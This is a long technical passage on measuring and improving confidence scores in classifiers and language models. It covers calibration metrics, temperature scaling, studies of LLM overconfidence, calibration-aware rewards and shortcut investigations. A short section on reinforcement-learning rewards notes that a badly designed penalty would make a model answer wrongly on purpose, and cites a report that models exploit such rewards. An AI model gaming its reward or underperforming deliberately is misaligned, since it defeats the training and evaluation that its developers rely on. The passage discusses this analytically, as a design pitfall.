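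OpenAI now sells probabilities through a separate product, the Decisions API, which became generally available in October 2026. It uses the smaller model GPT-6 Luna to answer what OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) calls questions with bounded answers. One of its three answer types, the "predicate", returns the probability that a condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asked whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. The API cost 10 cents per million input tokens.

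In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) list four competing decision models: TypeSafe's Jev (the first), Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef. A developer could ask a decision model whether an answer from GPT-6 Astra is correct, but the result would be the decision model's estimate, not GPT-6 Astra's own confidence.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It ranks well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have one property without the other, and which one matters depends on the use. A company that can afford to check only one answer in ten needs a good ranking to find the least certain tenth. A company that wants to check an answer whenever the check costs less than the expected damage needs calibration. If an error costs five times as much as a check,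 checking pays off when the answer has less than an 80% chance of being right, so 0.8 is the correct score threshold only if the scores are calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

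Suppose a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and three answers in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

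$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

In the example, each right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 2.85, which gives a Brier score of 0.285.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower in six, and the other 12 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

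The table compares these scores with two others that the model could have given for the same ten answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.6 for the other five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 for the right answers, 0.45 for the wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this weakness of ECE. The third row separates right predictions from wrong ones perfectly but has the worst ECE. The Brier score combines calibration and separation into one number, so it can't show which one is missing.

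ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right, the ECE would be 0.25 with separate bins. In one wide bin, the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.6 would partly cancel, and the ECE would be 0.05. Small samples also cause error. Even a perfectly calibrated model can't get exactly 90% of five answers right, so its measured ECE will be above zero.

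### Temperature scaling

The standard way to repair a classifier's calibration is to divide all its logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the logits of two labels differ by 2, the top probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A temperature of 2 shrinks the difference to 1 and lowers the probability to 0.73, while a temperature below 1 would raise the probability. The predicted label never changes because the same label has the largest logit at any temperature.

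A developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest average loss on labelled examples that the model did not see in training. If all these examples had a logit gap of 2 and the model got 73% of them right, the best T would be about 2.

Temperature scaling can't correct every error in the scores, because it applies the same temperature to all of them. In the example with ten answers, a temperature of 2 lowers 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.55, and the ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.10. No temperature can bring both groups' scores to 0.6. With two labels, the method also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve the AUROC.

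### Early results on calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) showed that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On a 100-class image dataset, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a modern 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. One likely reason is that once a large network gets nearly every training example right, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident.

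Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network to 1.3%. It also reduced ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% for a classifier of film reviews from SST, and from 8.0% to 4.1% for one that sorts news articles into 20 topics. On another news collection, the model's ECE started at 0.9% and didn't improve.

The next generation of text models started out better. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on three tasks. On data like their training data, both had an ECE below 3%. Each task also had a test set from a different source. In the hardest case, the models had learned to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence and then faced a collection designed to mislead such models. These are the results for RoBERTa, whose accuracy was 82% on the familiar data and 42% on the new data:

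| Method | ECE, familiar data | ECE, new data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| Label smoothing | 8.8% | 2.1% |

Temperature scaling barely helped on the new data because Desai and Durrett had fitted the temperature on the familiar data. The best temperature was 1.10 for the familiar data and 2.77 for the new data. Label smoothing instead changes the training targets, in this case giving the correct answer 0.9 and splitting the remaining 0.1 among the others. This makes the model less confident on all inputs, which improves calibration on difficult new data but worsens it on familiar data. A developer therefore has to measure calibration on the kind of text the model will receive.

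### How well calibrated are current language models?

Large language models are overconfident on average, but the error depends heavily on how hard the task is. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for their confidence on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, which were hard for them, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

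To vary only the difficulty of the task, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models then stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers computed the real chance from official US life tables. For 1 year, the average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the real chance did.

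Reasoning models did much better than chat models on this task. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real chance, compared with 0.48. The two groups also differed in size and age, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with three runs each. Besides spatial puzzles and calculations, they asked for single words from famous books and for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The last column of the table is an added comparison: the Brier score that each model would have got by stating its own average accuracy every time.

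| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
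| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

The best models were about as good as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by far. On questions about unknowable facts, most models gave a confidence of 25%, although their answers were correct more often than that.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which has a Brier score of 0.1875. That comparison is unfair to the models. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would have a score of 0.24, because the Brier score penalises uncertainty in the middle of the range most. The last column is a better standard. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, beats it, so its confidence did carry useful information.

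Small models do worse when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights state almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does.

Even the specialised decision models need checking. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) ran Jev on messages from BANKING77, the 77-label collection used to test SemLa. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting one temperature on 50 labelled messages reduced the calibration error by a third. Husain and Saha warn against acting on every probability above 0.50 without checking whether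 that threshold suits the task.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to express uncertainty.

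Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

An answer given with confidence 0.9 scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.9 scores 0.27 on average, while stating 0.6 scores 0.36, the maximum. In general, stating an answer's true probability p of being right scores p² on average, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

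Some calibration penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed rewards and lose the most accuracy on harder questions.

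Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. The table shows the results on new questions of the same kind and the average ECE on six other datasets.

| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE elsewhere |
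|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, average token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Reward with Brier score, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On other data it halved the error, but the remaining error was still large. The token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers better than any other method did, although Damani and colleagues rate them as poor. They were badly calibrated, but a simple rescaling might have fixed that.

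A related method works for models that choose from fixed options, as *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains. The program draws an option a with probability $p_a$ and gives a reward of $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average update is then

$$\sum_a p_a (c_a - p_a)\nabla \log p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

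The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so training lowers it. The method is useful when the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right, as when a message goes to one department and nobody finds out which other department could have handled it. An open copy of Jev uses this reward, but TypeSafe has not published the details of its own reward.

A developer with access to a model's weights may not have to retrain it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent how likely they are to be right and the confidence they state along nearly perpendicular directions (a cosine below 0.04). Shifting the representation so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error. But the internal estimate is not always so good. A linear classifier that Damani and colleagues trained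 on their model's final-layer representations had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA.

### Displaying the score

A single number such as "91%" takes the least space but can suggest too much precision. With ten samples, "7 of 10 answers agreed" is more accurate than "70% confident". If the developer has checked the calibration, the display can show the measured accuracy, for example "right about nine times in ten on similar reviews".

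A bar for each alternative shows how close the other answers came. For a classifier with 77 labels, three or four bars are enough, plus one for all the rest. The bars can also show groups of sampled answers, such as eight for Paris and two for Lyon. If the model gives percentages in its reply, the prompt has to ask about every option. Michael and colleagues did this and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to 1.

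A reliability diagram summarizes the model's record over many answers and is mainly for developers. It plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. In the example with ten answers, the point for 0.6 lies on the diagonal and the point for 0.9 lies well below it, at an accuracy of 0.6. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin. A histogram of the confidences underneath adds these counts, so readers can discount a large gap that comes from, say, three answers.

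Shading uncertain words shows which parts of a long answer are in doubt. The simplest method colours each token by its probability, but this mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. In "The film came out in 1994", the word "came" may have a low probability only because "was released" would also fit. A low probability for "1994" suggests that the date may be wrong. A display can therefore shade only names, numbers and dates. For models that don't return token probabilities, it can shade each claim by the share of repeated samples that support it.

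## What a confidence score leaves unexplained

A score such as "positive, 91%" gives no reason for the answer, even if it is perfectly calibrated. A confidence score is therefore not an explanation if an explanation has to name a cause.

There are still two arguments for counting a confidence score as an explanation. First, it answers users' question about how far they can rely on an output. Second, a developer can edit the text and watch the score change, as in the earlier example, where changing "best and most" to "worst and least" reversed the prediction. The same approach works on a language model's written reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds phrases that accompany high confidence, then discourages or encourages their use to test whether they affect confidence.

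The second argument is better, but its explanation comes from comparing two texts, and the score is only used to measure the difference. The score is useful for this only if confidence falls when the evidence for an answer is removed.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this by deleting the words that seemed to matter least:

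1. Score each word by how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls without it. (To save time, they estimated this from the gradient.)
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Repeat for as long as the prediction stays the same.

To find the shortest possible remnants, they followed up to five orders of deletion at once. They used three tasks: SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph; SNLI, the sentence pairs described earlier; and VQA, in which a model answers questions about photos. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

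The shortened inputs averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", but the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the first sentence described a man and woman dancing in the street. The second shrank to "dancing", and the model still labeled it a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.71.

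For the human tests, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers saw the originals and another saw the remnants. The last column shows the results of a repeat after the remedy described below was applied.

| Task | People's score on originals | On remnants | On remnants after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
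| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Workers also compared each remnant with a version cut to the same length by removing words at random. They preferred the remnant only 42% to 62% of the time, so the words the model needed looked almost random to them.

The search tends to find shortened inputs that keep the model confident, because each step deletes the word whose loss should lower confidence least. The result therefore shows that such inputs lie close to ordinary ones, but does not show that models are confident about nonsense in general. The paragraph or photo, which was left intact, may also have helped the model, though Feng and colleagues report similar results for tasks with a single text, such as sentiment analysis.

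To fix this, they trained the model further, both to give the right answers to ordinary examples a high probability and to spread the probability widely on remnants. Accuracy barely changed, and the remnants grew to 5.0, 2.2 and 2.9 words. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't help. The gains on SNLI were small, and people did slightly worse on its "neither" class. Temperature scaling can't replace this training, because it can't single out the remnants.

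A developer can run the test on a classifier with TextAttack, a software library that includes it as a ready-made recipe.

Tests on current language models only partly resemble this one. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% to 99% of the items in three collections of sentence pairs when all nouns were removed. With intact input, its most common answer accounted for 51% to 64%. The OLMo 3 models were less affected. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that an average of 65% of the characters in prompts with worked examples could be removed without changing the content of the output, and up to 87% for a model with 70 billion weights. But a shortened prompt may still make sense, and both results concern answers rather than confidence, so they don't settle whether current models are as sure of meaningless remnants as the models of 2018 were.

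### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

Calibration is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives every one of 1,000 reviews a confidence of 80%:

| Reviews | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramas | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Documentaries | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet the score is 10 points too low for dramas and 15 too high for documentaries. Temperature scaling can't fix this because both groups have the same score, so it would change both by the same amount.

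The mistake costs money. If a check costs $1 and an error costs $5, checking nothing costs $1,000 (200 errors), and checking everything also costs $1,000. Checking only the documentaries costs $700, made up of $400 for the checks and $300 for the 60 errors among the dramas.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, even when groups overlap. Only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every conceivable group, so the collection is limited to groups that a simple enough rule can identify. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to chatbot answers, where one group might be medical questions. The score would then be calibrated on average over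 medical questions, but might still be miscalibrated for questions about rare diseases.

Often nobody knows which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for them automatically. They subtract the confidence in each answer from its result (1 or 0) and average the difference over similar inputs. In the example, the average is 0.10 for dramas and −0.15 for documentaries. Their program learns a measure of similarity that makes these averages as large as possible, with a penalty for neighbourhoods that are too small.

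They tested 12 base models, which had learned only to predict text, on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error of the worst group exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. These groups contained 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often made it worse where it had been good. Their method locates a problem without explaining it, so someone still has to read the texts. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that hundreds of models at Meta use their multicalibration method, which doesn't need a list of protected groups.

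### Unfamiliar text

A change in the mix of texts alone can break calibration. If 800 of the next 1,000 reviews are of documentaries, accuracy falls to 70% while the confidence stays at 80%.

Texts unlike anything in the training data are a harder problem. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 over its labels, so it can't assign any probability to "none of these". Its confidence also depends on a text's distance from the decision boundary, not on its distance from the training texts. The comedy review had the representation (2, 1, −1) and a confidence of 0.91. A text at (4, 2, −2) would get 0.99, even if no training review were near it.

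Wallace and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with a score based on the labels of an input's nearest neighbours in the training data. The score counts those labels however far away the neighbours are, so a developer should check the distances too.

### What the number refers to in a language model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a film came out, and repeated samples give different answers. There are at least three possible reasons:

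- The wording varies, as in "1994" and "It was released in 1994".
- The model is unsure of the fact and answers sometimes 1994 and sometimes 1995.
- The question has two meanings. The film had its festival premiere in 1994 and reached cinemas in 1995, so both answers are right.

The probability of one exact answer depends on all three. Grouping samples by meaning removes the first but can't separate the other two, because five answers for each year give a semantic entropy of 0.69 in both cases. A developer can tell them apart by asking about the premiere and the cinema release separately. If the model then gives one consistent year for each, the uncertainty came only from the ambiguous question.

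Answers can also depend on how a clear question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares how much answers vary between paraphrases with how much they vary in total. Llama 2-Chat was more sensitive to phrasing than its base model.

A language model's confidence in the meaning of its answer can be well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested, even the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

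One proposed explanation for calibration is that training removes errors in confidence that are easy to correct. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its training loss, so training should already have done this. The explanation applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely each possible meaning of its answer is. A model that reasons in writing first usually can't, and calibration on mathematics was indeed poor. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it.

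### Stated confidence and internal signals

A percentage in a chatbot's reply is generated text, and it may be only weakly related to the model's internal probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, they compared these ratings with the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135. When the ratings and probabilities were first averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48, so plots of these averages make the agreement look much stronger than it is for individual answers.

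Many confidence ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to distinguish between answers. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised the stated confidence but weakened its link to the probabilities.

A stated confidence score can be meaningful even when the correlation is weak. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce this score, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's representation at the line break after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers copied that representation from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer before it reaches the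 request for a rating, and to retrieve the result later.

Stated confidence draws on more than token probabilities, but it was no better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that internal signals separated right from wrong answers about as poorly as a calibrated confidence score did (0.59 and 0.62). The way researchers compare scores can also change which one looks better, even for the same answers, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026).

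### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into a chatbot by training it on example answers, human preferences or rewards. It usually makes the model more accurate but its confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities averaged 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained versions. It rose to 0.22 when the prompt used the usual chat format.

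Stated confidence suffers too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, its ECE averaged 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for post-trained ones.

Calibration depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while further training on preferences made it clearly overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for Qwen3-4B and finds that reinforcement learning also worsened calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident.

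Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right, answer B has a 40% chance, and a right answer earns one point. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average. A model that always answers A earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears in their own turn of the conversation than when the same answer appears in the user's. The difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "True", and 18 points when the model stated a percentage. Presenting answers as the user's improved calibration without retraining. But the test covered all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, so almost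 any change that lowers confidence would appear to improve calibration. The benefit may be smaller for answers that the model chose itself.

Training can also repair some of the damage, as the reward with a Brier score did. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training made a model uncertain when it was wrong, where it had previously been confident, apparently by making better use of a signal the model already contained.

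### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so an unsure model scores better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

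"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer scores one point and declining to answer scores zero. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model does better to decline. At a 95% chance, the average is 0.5, so the model should answer.

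The argument explains why models guess, but it is a weaker explanation of why their confidence scores are too high. These tests ignore the scores, so a model could guess and honestly report 30% confidence without losing points. They don't reward honest scores either, which is why *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls for tests to measure calibration as well.

Calibration wouldn't eliminate the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A confidence score can still flag such guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

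### What a score can establish, and how to check

| Claim | Does the score establish it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is more doubtful than that one | Yes, if the score ranks well | Measure AUROC on labelled answers |
| Answers with this score are right 80% of the time | Only on text like the text used for calibration | Label a fresh sample of what the model now receives |
| The same holds for documentaries | No | Measure calibration by group, and search for unknown groups |
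| The text resembles the training data | No | Compare its distance to the nearest training texts with typical distances |
| The model used sensible evidence | No | Delete that evidence, and run input reduction |
| The fact is in doubt, not the wording or the question | No | Group samples by meaning, paraphrase the question and ask each reading separately |
| The stated percentage matches the model's probabilities | No | Compare the two where possible, look for clustering near the top, and vary the tone of the prompt |
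| The model had a particular reason for its answer | No | Change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes |

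## Investigating a learned shortcut with all three methods

A developer can use training examples and maps to find a possible cause to test. The following hypothetical investigation uses them together with confidence scores on a film-review classifier. All its numbers are invented.

### The word "festival"

The classifier wrongly labels the review "It bored the festival audience from start to finish" positive, with a confidence of 0.93. The developer does not yet know why. This may be one of the confident errors that even a well-calibrated classifier makes.

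The developer looks up the review's ten nearest neighbours in the last layer. Eight of them contain the word "festival", and all eight are positive. Only 100 of the 1,000 training reviews contain the word, so ten random reviews would include about one. The model therefore represents this review much like other reviews that mention festivals. The word may have caused the error, but this is still a guess, since the reviews may be close only because they share a topic. If a copy of the model saved before training on the labels gives much the same neighbours, that training did not create the grouping.

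Next, the developer counts labels. Of the 100 reviews with "festival", 95 are positive, compared with 405 of the other 900. The odds of a positive label are 19 to 1 with the word and about 0.8 to 1 without it, so the odds ratio is about 23. A model could therefore use the word as a shortcut, but this one may not have learned to. The word could also be fair evidence, if festivals tend to select good films.

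The developer then maps 1,000 new reviews and colours each dot by its correct label. The map shows a positive and a negative region, with a few negative dots scattered on the positive side. The developer then recolours the dots by whether the review contains "festival". A compact group appears inside the positive region, and it includes most of those negative reviews. If the reviews in this group are also close together in the full space, the pattern goes beyond one review. But the map and the neighbours come from the same representations, so they are not independent evidence. A shared topic could still explain both.

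Deleting "festival" from the review lowers the score for "positive" from 0.93 to 0.31 and changes the label. This is the first evidence that the model uses the word, but it covers only one review, and the prediction might be so fragile that deleting any word would change it. The developer therefore tries deleting other words and replacing "festival" with "preview", then adds each of those two words separately to negative reviews that the model classified correctly. If adding "festival" to 200 such reviews changes the label to positive for 70 of them, while adding "preview" does so for only four, the model's reliance on "festival" extends beyond the original review.

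To find out whether the training data caused the shortcut, the developer balances the data. They replace 45 of the positive festival reviews with negative festival reviews, and 45 negative reviews without the word with positive reviews that also lack it. There are still 100 festival reviews, now split evenly, and 500 reviews with each label. The retrained model gives the original review, with "festival" in it, a score of 0.22.

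The imbalance is now the likely source of the error. But two training runs can differ by chance, and the 90 new reviews may have helped in some other way. The developer should retrain several times on each dataset, and also after replacing 90 reviews at random. The new model may rely on a related word, such as "premiere". Testing it on negative festival reviews from another source would help reveal that.

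### Neighbours and influential examples in published cases

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a similar shortcut. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with the word "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", while "book" had moved close to "perfect". A t-SNE map showed the same change.

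To measure the shortcut, the researchers took the 100 nearest neighbours of a word before and after training and scored both sets with a model trained on unfiltered reviews. For "movie", the neighbours' probability of "positive" changed by an average of 67.4 percentage points after training on filtered reviews, but by only 0.09 points after training on unfiltered ones. This comparison rules out a shared topic as the explanation, which a list of neighbours alone can't do.

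Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, used influence scores instead. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model with five random seeds. Confidence in the prediction fell on average by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for sentence pairs. Removing random examples lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and made almost no difference for sentence pairs.

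Han and colleagues suspected that the model judged sentence pairs by word overlap. One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs weren't about managers, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price".

They then fitted a curve to the word overlap and influence score of every training example. A U shape means that overlap is high among both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents. The coefficient that measures this shape averaged about 0.0033 for test pairs with complete overlap and 0.00065 for ordinary pairs. The coefficient was almost the same whether or not the model said that the second sentence followed, so it can't show that overlap decided the answer. Han and colleagues call such a pattern a necessary but not sufficient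 sign that the model used a shortcut.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020), Rajani, Krause and colleagues found shortcuts using neighbours alone. They trained BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs from SNLI. The model wrongly labelled a pair about a man in "a white shirt and an orange shirt" as a contradiction, and the four nearest neighbours they show were all contradictions that mentioned colours. LIME, which estimates each word's effect by changing the input many times, confirmed that the model relied on colour words.

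Adding training pairs that people had minimally edited to change the label corrected this error but introduced a new shortcut. The model now associated "not" with contradictions, and its accuracy fell by 10% on pairs that contained a negation but whose second sentence followed from the first. A developer who balances the festival reviews could cause a similar problem.

Rajani and colleagues also changed the labels of 10% of the training pairs (about 167), then searched for the wrong labels. They flagged a training pair if it was the nearest neighbour of a new pair but its label differed from the model's prediction for the new pair. This found 73% of the altered pairs, and 84% of the flagged pairs had been altered. When they ranked the pairs by training loss instead, they had to go through about 65% of the data to find as many. Real labelling errors are probably harder to find than random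 ones, because they are more often borderline cases.

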